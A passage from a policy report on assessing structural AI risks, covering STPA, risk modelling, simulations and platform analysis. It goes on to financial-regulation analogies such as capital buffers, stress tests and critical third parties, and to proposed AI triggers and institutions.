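| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Damages of $1 billion, with no single-incident condition | The harm must involve a weapon or conduct that would be a crime |
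| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | Effects on "society as a whole" | Possibly at "specific to" the most advanced capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Economic security and concentration of power in Appendix 1.1 | Appendix 1.4 omits it, so the developer decides |
| Digital Services Act | Any foreseeable negative effect on rights or public health | Most workplace AI is not a platform or search engine |

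## Methods for assessing effects beyond the single model

No test of a model can track a shortage of people who can check AI's work. To include such a harm, an assessor also has to study the organisations, markets and platforms around the model. Some methods for doing this have a long record in safety engineering, while others are still mostly proposals.

### What a list of risks leaves out

Many AI rules rate each system against a list of risks and regulate the riskier systems more strictly. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that this approach assumes that regulators can list the risks in advance, that causes lead to effects along stable paths, and that rules restrain companies without changing how the whole system behaves. The third assumption looks weakest, because companies reorganise their work around rules.

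Paz imagines a law that requires bias audits for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring. Firms respond by splitting one system into several parts, such as a filter, a ranking tool and a human reviewer, so that each part falls below the law's threshold. Even auditing every part might miss the combined bias. If auditors accept any stage that women pass at least 80% as often as men, they would accept three stages at 85% each, even though women would get through all three only 61% as often as men. Paz adds that smaller firms may leave the market because they can't afford to reorganise.

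Paz goes too far in concluding that, because risk is not a property of a single system, better risk models cannot solve the problem. An auditor who compared the people who applied with the people who were hired would find the 61% with ordinary arithmetic. The example is a good argument for measuring outcomes across a whole process, but it is a thought experiment and doesn't show how often firms respond this way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) makes the related point that AI agents may be safe individually and still behave unsafely as a group.

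### Safety as a control problem

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends different techniques for different kinds of risk. Traditional risk management suits harms with a fairly direct path, such as an attacker using a model's help to make a biological weapon. For harms that come from feedback loops and unforeseen interactions, Chin recommends methods including systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

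System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Many older methods look for parts that might break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Engineers use it in aviation, railways and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) suggests that AI developers try it, because their safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way to find hazards.

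An imaginary hospital shows how it works. The emergency department buys an AI system for triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs treatment. The system is more accurate than most nurses and passes every test. When it arrives, 40 nurses can triage without it, and the department needs 20 of them to stay safe during an outage. The analysis has four stages:

1. Name the losses and the hazards. The loss is that patients die because they waited too long. A hazard is a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and here it is having fewer than 20 nurses who can triage unaided. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: the hospital must always have at least 20.
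2. Draw who controls whom, and what each controller can see. The board sets budgets and targets, the department's manager sets rotas and training, and the AI advises the nurses. The manager sees waiting times and how often nurses overrule the AI, but not how well they would do without it.
3. Take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities, which the table applies to one action, scheduling practice shifts without the AI.
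4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen. The manager may never schedule practice because waiting times look excellent, or because practice slows the department down and the board judges managers on speed.

| How the action can be unsafe | Practice shifts without the AI |
|---|---|
| Missing | The manager never schedules any, and skills fade |
| Harmful when given | The manager schedules one during a flu outbreak, and patients wait too long |
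| Badly timed | Practice starts after most of the experienced nurses have left |
| Wrong duration | Practice stops after a week, and nurses forget what they learned |

Given these answers, the hospital should test nurses on past cases without the AI and report the results to the board. The manager should schedule practice in quiet periods, and the board should exempt those shifts from its waiting-time target. The board should also decide in advance how far the number of capable nurses can fall before extra training must start. None of these requirements concerns the model's accuracy, but they are plausibly needed, given the clinicians who became worse at finding tumours unaided.

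So far this is an organisational risk, because the hospital could fix it alone. It becomes structural if a hospital that pays for practice keeps losing its nurses to hospitals that don't. An analyst can extend the diagram to other hospitals, nursing schools and the health ministry, and may find that nobody in it controls how many nurses in the country can triage unaided. STPA can reveal this gap, but it can't create a body to fill it or give hospitals a reason to train nurses. It will also miss the gap if the analyst includes only the one hospital. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that early decisions about scope determine which effects an assessment emphasises.

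The best evidence that STPA is practical comes from Google. Mylius reports that two engineers there, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot dealt with reliability inside one company, which controlled everything the analysis covered. Investigators have applied a related method to the 2008 financial crisis, so the approach can cover many independent actors, at least in hindsight.

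Mylius also answers several objections to STPA. Analysts can limit the work by starting with the most serious loss, and companies can train staff who lack experience. STPA relies on judgement and produces no probabilities, but Mylius thinks this may be appropriate for unprecedented events, where there is little data to calculate them from.

### Linking capability to harm

A hospital group choosing between remedies would still want to know how much harm each prevents, which risk modelling tries to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building traces the steps from a capability, through the way people deploy it, to a harm. Risk estimation then gives each step a probability or a size. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds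 that researchers often develop the two parts separately. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes social conditions among the steps, so a hospital's staffing could be one of them.

Suppose that 200 hospitals use the same AI triage system, each receives 30 urgent patients a day, and the system has a 10% chance each year of failing everywhere for one day. Without it, nurses who have kept in practice miss 2% of urgent patients, and nurses who haven't miss 8%. An outage affects 6,000 urgent patients, of whom nurses miss 120 if they have kept in practice and 480 if they haven't. Given the 10% chance of an outage, that averages 12 or 48 missed patients a year. The expected harm is four times as high when nurses are out of practice, even though the AI's test score is the same.

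The same average can also describe very different patterns of harm. If the 200 hospitals used unrelated systems, each with the same 10% risk, unpractised nurses would still miss 48 patients a year on average, but at about 20 different hospitals on different days. With one shared system, there would typically be nine years without an outage and then 480 missed patients in a single day. Analysts who assume that outages are independent will overlook the second pattern. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, although this is rarely justified. One reason is the work of modelling dependence, since five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45.

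They identify several other gaps:

- Most risk models are snapshots. One leading proposal uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows carry probabilities from causes to effects. In the standard form no chain of arrows can lead back to its start, so the network can't directly show a feedback loop. It could include the 8% miss rate, but not the way a reliable AI leads to less practice and so raises that rate.
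- Analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so their total is likely to be a lower bound. That may be good enough for comparing remedies, but it is a poor basis for calling a system safe.
- Benchmarks show that a capability exists, not how often people will use it or with what result. Experts have to fill the gap, and few know both AI and the field in question.
- Forecasters can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened.

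Jackson and colleagues concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and some of the ways people could lose control of AI. They leave out job losses, though they think some of the same questions about method may apply there. Slow harms are easier to assess in one respect, because their early stages leave records. For example, a hospital that forecasts a loss of skill among its nurses can test them a year later to see whether the forecast was right.

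### Scenarios and simulations

Kilian proposes scenario mapping, simulation and exploratory foresight to study how structural risks develop. In scenario mapping, a group chooses a few uncertain forces and works through their combinations. For the hospitals, the forces might be whether a single supplier dominates and whether hospitals keep training nurses. These give four possible futures. In the worst, one supplier dominates and hospitals have stopped training nurses.

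The method doesn't specify which forces the group should choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests having some people invent scenarios and others estimate the losses, as insurance underwriters do. The paper shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions about cost, this gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. Those assumptions may not hold for a harm that no insurer has priced.

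System dynamics also tracks change over time. It represents the world as stocks, such as the number of skilled nurses, and the flows that increase or reduce them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats expertise as a stock that grows through study and practice and otherwise declines. In its model, no amount of study fully replaces practice in many high-stakes jobs. If AI takes over the routine work, the stock shrinks unless people practise in realistic simulations, which AI could help to provide.

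In the hospital, suppose that a fifth of the nurses who can triage unaided leave each year, and only two others learn to do so. The stock of such nurses falls from 40 to 34, then to about 29, 25 and 22, and drops just below the safe minimum of 20 in the fifth year. It eventually settles at 10, when two nurses leave and two learn each year. Keeping it at 20 would require four nurses to learn each year.

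The same calculation gives the hospital a trigger, a value fixed in advance at which it must act. If extra training takes a year, the hospital has to start it when 23 capable nurses are left, because about 20 will remain a year later. If the hospital tests its nurses only once a year, it may notice the fall up to a year late, so it has to act on any result below 26. A fuller model would include experienced nurses training new ones, which creates a reinforcing loop whose gain affects how far the stock falls.

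Agent-based simulation represents individual people or firms, who follow rules and react to one another. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) proposes that governments test AI regulations this way before adopting them. The paper's example simulates engineering students at a university in Argentina. Paz fitted the simulated students' behaviour to real records, then changed the university's rules in the simulation. Higher pass rates or looser deadlines helped only modestly on their own, but they helped much more when the university also shortened its chains of compulsory courses, the longest of which had 14. Some combinations backfired. Removing barriers without improving preparation could keep struggling students enrolled for longer without reducing dropout.

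Paz argues that firms adapt to regulations much as students adapt to course rules. That is a reason to simulate firms, but results about students can't show how strongly firms would react.

Other methods simulate AI policy itself. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, which draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. It gives language models only evidence from before a policy decision, then scores how well they predict whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect and who will gain or lose.

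*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses generative agents, simulated actors whose choices come from an AI model, to study AI adoption. Such a simulation could test whether insurance that protects each firm also encourages firms to rely on the same suppliers. If so, each firm might be safer while many firms became more likely to fail together, and an assessor who studied one firm at a time would miss this shared risk.

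Using language models to simulate how firms respond to a policy assumes that the models choose as managers would. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* notes that language-model agents tend to drift towards consensus when real people would keep disagreeing. If simulated firms all made similar choices, the cause might therefore be the language models rather than the policy.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates regulation in general, using firms that learn by trial and error how close they can get to a legal limit. When the rules were precise enough for a computer to read, a measure of how much the firms' actual conduct clustered near the limit was 0.411, 12% higher than the 0.367 under ambiguous rules. In the data that the simulated enforcers saw, the same measure was 0.403 under precise rules, 43% higher than the 0.281 under ambiguous ones. All of the data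 are synthetic, and the paper claims only that its assumptions are enough to produce gaming, but this is still a useful warning for anyone who publishes an exact threshold.

### When a model joins a platform

Hacker and colleagues propose "reciprocal risk analysis" for AI built into search engines and social networks. It has three parts:

1. Reassess the platform's existing risks now that it contains AI.
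2. Reassess the model's risks given the platform's users and reach.
3. Look for new risks that neither the platform nor the model has alone.

Assessing the wider effects of Microsoft's Bing means asking how a chatbot inside a search engine changes the way people find information, as well as how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose that 100,000 people ask a social network's chatbot when an election takes place, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong, so 100 people get the wrong date. If ten of them post it and the network shows each post to 5,000 others, 50,000 more people may see it. If the chatbot searches recent posts, it may then retrieve these posts and repeat the mistake more often. A test of the model alone would measure only the initial error rate, and an assessment of the network without its chatbot would miss the source of the error.

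Assessing effects beyond the single model may also change the remedy. Hacker and colleagues argue that a company dealing with biased AI output on a platform may need to adjust its recommendation system as well as the model, even if users then spend less time there.

Recital 118 of the EU AI Act presumes that a large platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act has also met the matching duties for its built-in AI models, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if platforms assess the model and platform together. Their three parts amount to a checklist, and an assessor would still need something like STPA or a simulation to carry out the third. Grok on X would have been a suitable case for such an assessment, because its owner could have acted on all the findings.

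### What a safety framework could use

Mylius matches STPA's results to existing parts of developers' safety frameworks, such as monitoring and emergency procedures. The other methods could contribute too.

| Method | What it delivers | Possible use in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Missing or late actions, and information that nobody collects | Requirements for monitoring, emergency procedures and outside scrutiny |
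| Risk modelling | A range for the harm in each scenario | Thresholds based on expected harm, and a ranking of safeguards |
| Scenario mapping | Futures for which there is no data yet | New areas of risk to research |
| System dynamics | The speed of a decline and the time left to act | The value of a trigger, and how often to measure |
| Agent-based simulation | Ways in which firms might adapt to a rule | A trial of a threshold before publication |
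| Reciprocal risk analysis | Risks created by joining a model to a platform | A fresh assessment before each major integration |

A developer could adopt the first row most easily because it controls its own monitoring and procedures. In the hospital case, it could promise to warn customers about outages and supply past cases for practice, but it could not make the hospitals hold the practice shifts.

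### Validation, disagreement and paperwork

Models of society are hard to validate. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show that a model of catastrophe is right before the catastrophe happens, yet the model's purpose is to prevent it. They suggest partial checks, such as testing individual steps in a model by experiment, comparing several models and varying uncertain inputs.

In the hospital example, practice shifts reduce the number of missed patients from 48 a year to 12. A backup system that halves the chance of an outage reduces it to 24, so practice is better. But if unpractised nurses miss only 3% of urgent patients, the starting figure is 18, practice still gives 12, and the backup gives 9. The backup is better whenever the miss rate is below 4%. The hospitals therefore know to measure that rate first, even though nobody has validated the whole model.

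Different disciplines may also reach findings that don't fit together. Hacker and colleagues cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue in their work on this "convergence problem" that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to settle on one account. An engineer might say the hospitals need a backup system, while an economist says they need a subsidy for training. Jackson and colleagues note that models can give different estimates of a harm's size and still identify the same remedy as best, in which case the dispute matters less. If the models also rank the remedies differently, somebody has to choose, and more analysis may not make that choice less political.

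The third objection is that assessment can turn into paperwork. Critics of the EU's systemic-risk rules call this "risk theatre", according to Hacker and colleagues, and Paz warns of "compliance without control". The problem is well known to safety engineers. Mylius cites advice to keep safety analysis focused on action from the Nimrod Review, an inquiry that followed the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they sell services to.

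Independent auditing helps, but the auditor can still check the wrong thing. The hospital could file a complete STPA every year while the number of nurses able to triage unaided fell from 40 to below 20. An inspector who read only the documents would approve them. Testing the nurses on past cases with the AI switched off would reveal the shortage in an afternoon.

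## Policy instruments tied to system-wide signals

A hospital controls its own staff, so it can decide in advance the minimum number of capable nurses it will accept before it starts extra training. When many firms share a risk, a public body has to set the threshold and make all of them respond. Financial regulators have the most experience with this, through the macroprudential policy they developed after the 2008 crisis.

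### The gap before 2008

Before the crisis, the Bank of England focused on inflation and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, focused on individual firms. The Bank of England's *Crisis and crash* quotes Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, admitting that this left an "under lap" between them.

Banks can endanger one another even when each behaves sensibly. Suppose ten banks each hold £100 billion of the same bonds and have £5 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If one bank sells a tenth of its bonds, the price falls by 0.3% and each bank loses about £0.3 billion. If all ten do the same, the price falls by 3% and each loses about £3 billion, more than half its capital. A supervisor who assessed each bank separately might have approved every sale.

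The *Turner Review*, the FSA's 2009 report on the crisis, found many cases of bad risk management inside firms, but also found that some well-run banks had suffered from developments they could not influence. It called for regulators to stop assuming they could identify and manage every risk firm by firm.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up when lending grows too fast and may use when a crisis comes. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from an international group of bank supervisors, sets out how to turn lending data into a suggested buffer:

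1. Divide the total debt of households and non-financial businesses by GDP.
2. Subtract the long-term trend of this ratio. The result is the credit gap.
3. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily). In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

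If debt is 130% of GDP and the trend is 124%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with £200 billion of these assets would then need another £2.5 billion of capital. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately. A bank that falls short faces limits on the dividends it can pay.

The buffer applies to every bank that lends in the country, whether or not it contributed to the boom. Foreign supervisors are expected to impose the same rate on their own banks' lending there. This deals with the collective action problem directly, because a bank that complies doesn't lose business to an exempt rival.

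The formula can mislead. If debt is 130% of GDP and the trend is 128%, a 5% fall in GDP raises the ratio to about 137% without any new borrowing. The suggested buffer would jump from zero to about 2.1% in a recession, when banks most need to use their capital. The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to treat the result as a starting point and to explain what other information they used. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the credit gap but defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

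The pandemic provided the first big test of releasing the buffer. In December 2019 the Bank of England announced that the UK rate would rise from 1% to 2% a year later. In March 2020 it cut the rate to zero with immediate effect. *The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit* (Bedayo and Galán, 2024), which covers 170 banks in 25 EU countries from 2013 to 2020, finds that releasing the buffer raised lending growth by up to 0.65 percentage points among the banks with the least capital to spare, an effect that lasted about nine months. *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply* (Dursun-de Neef, 2023) reports a much larger effect, a relative increase of about 5.6 percentage points in the average European bank's lending. Both results suggest that the release helped.

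There is less evidence that the buffer restrains a boom. Bedayo and Galán found that building it up reduced lending only briefly, and only at the banks with the least spare capital. The Basel Committee had described restraint as a side benefit, so this finding does not mean the buffer failed at its main purpose. But an instrument modelled on the buffer might help society absorb a shock from AI but not slow the build-up of risk beforehand.

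Regulators also had little buffer to release when the pandemic began (Reghezza, 2023). More countries now require a positive buffer even when risks are neither high nor low, according to Mondo Visione's *Basel Committee Publishes A Range Of Practices Report* (2024). Britain is keeping its 2% buffer while it considers lowering other capital requirements (Morningstar, *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements*, 2026). These countries have in effect decided not to rely on the signal arriving in time. The same reasoning would favour always keeping some people trained to work without AI, instead of waiting for evidence of a shortage.

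Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks governments set up macroprudential policy before economists understood how it works. "We do not even know the sign," he said, according to Central Banking's *Macro-prudential institutions were designed too hastily, Tucker warns*. The evidence from 2020 partly rebuts this criticism as it applies to releasing the buffer, but much less as it applies to building it up.

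### Stress tests

In a stress test, regulators describe an imaginary crisis and calculate how much capital each bank would have left. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups against the same imaginary recession. Ten fell short, and the regulators required them to raise about $75 billion in total within six months. The government promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise from investors. The test worked well because each shortfall led to a specific sum, a deadline and a fallback.

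Testing firms against a common scenario still doesn't show how their reactions affect one another. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England studied these effects in an exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. It asked what each would do after a market shock, worked out the combined effect on prices, and asked again. Some funds were counting on loans that banks didn't intend to make. But the exercise was exploratory and had no pass mark, so a bad result didn't automatically require anyone to act.

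Breeden expects the Bank's work on AI scenarios to inform future stress tests, including system-wide ones. Regulators could adapt the two-round method for AI traders by running the actual trading systems in a simulated market, since the owners may not be able to predict what their systems would do. To turn the result into an obligation, regulators would also have to decide beforehand how much simultaneous selling is too much.

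### Critical third parties

Under the British regime for critical third parties, the Treasury can designate a supplier if it judges that the supplier's failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the system. It uses no formula, and it consults the supplier and the regulators before deciding. Designation gives regulators power over the supplier's critical services, as the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains. They can demand information, assess how well the supplier would cope with a disruption, and make and enforce rules for it.

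According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk since 2017 and concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability unless regulators had more direct oversight. The 2023 Act followed, but the detailed rules under it apply only to designated suppliers (Morrison Foerster), so they bound nobody until July 2026, five years after the committee's warning.

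The second group of designations, in November, added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight reports that the Treasury expects the total to stay small. The regulators are still deciding how to recover the cost of oversight and have asked for views by 19 January 2027 (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which makes designated suppliers pay oversight fees. The EU regime covers 19 technology firms (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

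It is too early to say whether either regime reduces the damage from outages. Even if both do, they make the big suppliers more reliable without making banks less dependent on them.

### Where the analogy with AI holds

The analogy between finance and AI is strongest for common suppliers and correlated failures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advanced AI is deepening the connections between financial firms "through common technologies and providers". The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that heavy reliance on a few providers adds to the risk of disruption. If a shared AI model fails, it can harm many firms on the same day, as a fall in bond prices can. A supervisor can see that danger only by examining the firms together.

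The analogy is much weaker for measurement. Regulators can add up banks' exposures in pounds, using agreed weights for different kinds of loan. AI has no agreed balance sheet or unit of exposure. One AI supplier might have the most users, another might produce the most text, and a third might influence the most lending decisions. Which is most important depends on the harm in question, and a limit based on one measure would miss the other two.

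Bank capital can absorb almost any financial loss, whatever caused it, but no single reserve does the same for AI's effects on society. Spare nurses can't replace missing accountants, for example, and neither group can restore trust in the news, so each harm needs its own reserve.

The Basel Committee chose its thresholds of 2 and 10 points based on past banking crises, but there is no comparable record of AI crises. Hacker and colleagues add that AI systems have more opaque parts and stronger feedback loops than financial markets, which operate within relatively well-defined limits of capital and regulation. Some AI instruments therefore need new measurements before anyone can choose a sensible threshold.

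### Instruments for AI

**Worker support and taxation.** Proposals to protect workers from AI often specify an action but not what should trigger it. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from the use of their models. That October Anthropic published a list of policies grouped by the severity of disruption they were meant for, from training grants to taxes on AI use and national investment funds. The list did not specify the unemployment rate or wage loss at which a government should move from one group to the next. By contrast, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report quarterly on layoffs caused by AI, but would not require any action in response.

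American unemployment insurance already ties benefits to a system-wide signal. A state must offer up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years. The federal and state governments normally split the cost. A similar rule could extend support when young workers' job prospects worsen in occupations exposed to AI.

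Support doesn't need to depend on whether AI caused the losses. The 2001 and 2008 downturns hurt young workers in much the same way, and those workers needed help too. A tax on AI companies is harder to justify on the same signal, because the companies might have to pay for an ordinary recession. One option is to base the tax on profits. In the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to donate part of any extreme profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output (roughly $1.1 trillion a year). With a threshold that high, the clause would do nothing about early job losses.

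Who pays for a policy also affects whether it reduces the risk. Unemployment benefits help people after they lose work, but they give firms no new reason to train anyone. A levy on employers could give them one if firms that take on trainees get their money back. Since 2017, British employers with annual pay bills above £3 million have paid a 0.5% levy, which they can spend on apprenticeships. A government could raise the rate of such a levy when its labour data crossed a threshold.

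**Dependence on one supplier.** The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to consider concentration risk before they outsource an important function and to have a plan for leaving the supplier, and the firms bear the cost. A stricter option would be a cap like the one in the Basel rules, which generally limit a bank's exposure to one borrower to 25% of its core capital.

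A cap on how much each firm relies on any one AI supplier doesn't limit the risk to the whole system. If every bank split its AI work equally between the same two suppliers, each would satisfy a 50% cap, but an outage at one supplier would still disrupt half of every bank's AI work. If both suppliers used the same cloud company, a single fault there could stop all of that work. Regulators would therefore need to know what the suppliers depend on.

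A **circuit breaker** pauses trading after a sharp fall in prices. American exchanges stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index drops 7% in a day, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020. In 2025 advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, recommended stronger circuit breakers as one response to AI in finance. Stronger breakers would burden investors who couldn't trade during the pause.

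A trading pause gives people time to check whether the selling makes sense, but it can also encourage selling beforehand. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the breaker halted trading. AI traders could do this faster than people. Breeden also raises the possibility of designing trading agents' goals to take public policy into account. This would take effect before prices fell, but a firm whose agents held back might lose money to rivals whose agents did not.

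Regulatory thresholds can be based on reach as well as capability. Hacker and colleagues object that the EU AI Act's computing threshold may miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large models that few people use. The Digital Services Act uses reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Platforms above it bear the cost of complying and also pay a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income.

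The two approaches could work together. A capability test would catch a model that could help one person make a weapon, while a reach test would catch a weaker model that advises half the country. The AI Act already allows this to some extent, because the Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it, and the Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But Hacker and colleagues point out that these criteria remain tied to the Act's narrow definition of systemic risk.

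| Instrument | Proposer or existing law | Signal | Action | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | US law | A state's unemployment rate | Up to 13 more weeks | Federal and state governments |
| Tax on AI revenue | Amodei, 2025 | None | About 3% of revenue goes to the government | AI companies, and customers if prices rise |
| Windfall clause | O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020 | Profits as a share of world output | Donations | AI companies' owners |
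| Checks on supplier dependence | EU's DORA | Outsourcing of an important function | Risk assessment and exit plan | Financial firms |
| Circuit breaker | European Systemic Risk Board's advisers, 2025 | A sharp fall in prices | Trading pauses | Investors who want to trade |
| Duties based on reach | EU's Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | Risk assessment, mitigation and audit | Platforms |

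### How often a trigger gives a false alarm

Suppose a government promises to raise its training levy when payroll data show young workers in AI-exposed occupations falling behind past a set threshold. Employers pay the levy, and those that take on trainees get it back. The data are noisy, so they have a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in any quarter without a real problem.

If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 each quarter, the government should expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 false alarms over the 20 quarters in five years. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the rule requires two bad quarters in a row and the errors are independent, the chance that any given pair triggers a false alarm is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The expected number then falls to about 0.2 in five years, and the chance of at least one falls to about 16%.

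Requiring a problem to show up in the data for two consecutive quarters, instead of one, delays government action by at least a quarter. A harm that doubles every nine months grows by about 26% in that time. The delay is longer if the data sometimes miss a real problem. With an 80% chance of detection each quarter, the average wait is about 2.8 quarters, compared with 1.25 when one detection is enough.

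The errors may not be independent either. Suppose a change at the payroll company distorts its figures for several months, so that one false reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The chance of two false readings in a row is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, and the government should expect about one false alarm in five years instead of 0.2. A second source of data, such as tax records, would help more than another quarter of data from the same source.

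Well-known indicators give false alarms too. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the US government send people money automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The indicator had matched past recessions closely, but it crossed that threshold in July 2024 and no recession followed that year.

A gradual response reduces the harm from such mistakes. The training levy could start rising when young workers' shortfall reaches 5 points and peak at 15, much as the capital buffer rises between 2 and 10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' two estimates of the shortfall, 18 and 9 points, would then lead to the full increase and 40% of it, respectively, instead of all or nothing.

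### Gaming, rules and judgement

Firms can try to change an indicator without changing the risk. The Basel Committee anticipated this by having its indicator count all credit to households and businesses, including loans from lenders that aren't banks. If it had counted only bank loans, banks could have passed business to other lenders, and the indicator would have fallen while total credit kept growing.

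An economy-wide indicator is harder for one firm to manipulate than a figure based only on that firm. If each of 1,000 equal firms employs 100 juniors, a firm that relabels all of its senior staff as juniors barely changes the national figure. The firm has a much stronger incentive to misreport if its own levy depends on the number it reports. A government could therefore set the levy's rate using national data and divide the cost among firms by payroll, which is harder to disguise than job titles. This wouldn't stop an industry from lobbying to change how the government calculates the indicator.

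When a threshold applies to individual companies, they may dispute what counts towards it. The online retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly users in the EU but argued that only about 31 million counted towards the Digital Services Act's threshold, because the rest had not necessarily seen other sellers' products. An EU court rejected the argument in September 2025, partly because Zalando couldn't separate the two groups. AI companies could similarly dispute whether to count people who unknowingly use their models through another company's product.

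Fixed rules are predictable and make it hard for officials to put off unpopular decisions. Reghezza cites research suggesting that predictability also makes prudential policy more effective, since banks can plan for it. But a fixed rule can give the wrong answer, as the credit formula would in a recession. Officials with discretion can spot the error, but they can also find a reason to wait every time, especially if acting would anger a powerful industry.

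Hacker and colleagues report Palumbo's concern that officials' discretion to decide what counts as systemic risk under the EU's digital laws has a weaker democratic basis than in finance, where mandates and indicators are more explicit. A legislature could reduce this problem by choosing which harm to address and which indicator to use, and letting experts adjust the threshold.

Authorities setting the capital buffer must calculate and publish the figure a rule suggests, but they may set a different one if they explain why. For AI, the law could go slightly further and make action the default. For example, if simulations showed most AI traders selling at the same time after a moderate shock, the Bank of England might have six months either to make them hold more cash against their trades or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

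## Institutions with the mandate and power to act

The Bank of England could be told to act or explain itself because it already has staff, data and legal powers. No comparable body exists for most structural risks from AI. The shortage of people who can check AI's work, for example, would concern labour ministries, universities, professional regulators and any AI regulator, and each could reasonably say that the main cause lay elsewhere.

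To account for a risk like this one, a body needs:

- a mandate that covers the harm, however many firms contribute to it
- access to data before a crisis, including data that firms would rather keep private
- independence from the firms and ministries that would bear the cost of action
- a tool that changes what firms do, such as a training levy
- a duty to explain itself in public if the signal appears and it does nothing.

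The response to a structural risk can stall when institutions lack either the mandate or the power to act. British financial regulators, for example, could warn about cloud suppliers but had no direct power over them until the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

Few countries seem close to having all five for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that most had made more progress setting up institutions than on verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. For harms that build up slowly, the report recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment.

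### A single AI regulator

A single regulator would bring scarce expertise together and make it clear who was responsible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models. The government could then block a release, or even a training run inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

These powers are much better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than with a shortage of trained staff. Blocking one model would not make employers hire trainees, and employers could keep using older models. To deal with the shortage directly, the regulator would need powers over hiring and training in every profession, which would duplicate much of what other authorities do.

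Dividing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible. In the EU, a chatbot inside a social network can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues report that a 2025 European Commission proposal would leave advance investigations of such combinations entirely to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which would at least settle who is responsible for them.

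### The European Systemic Risk Board

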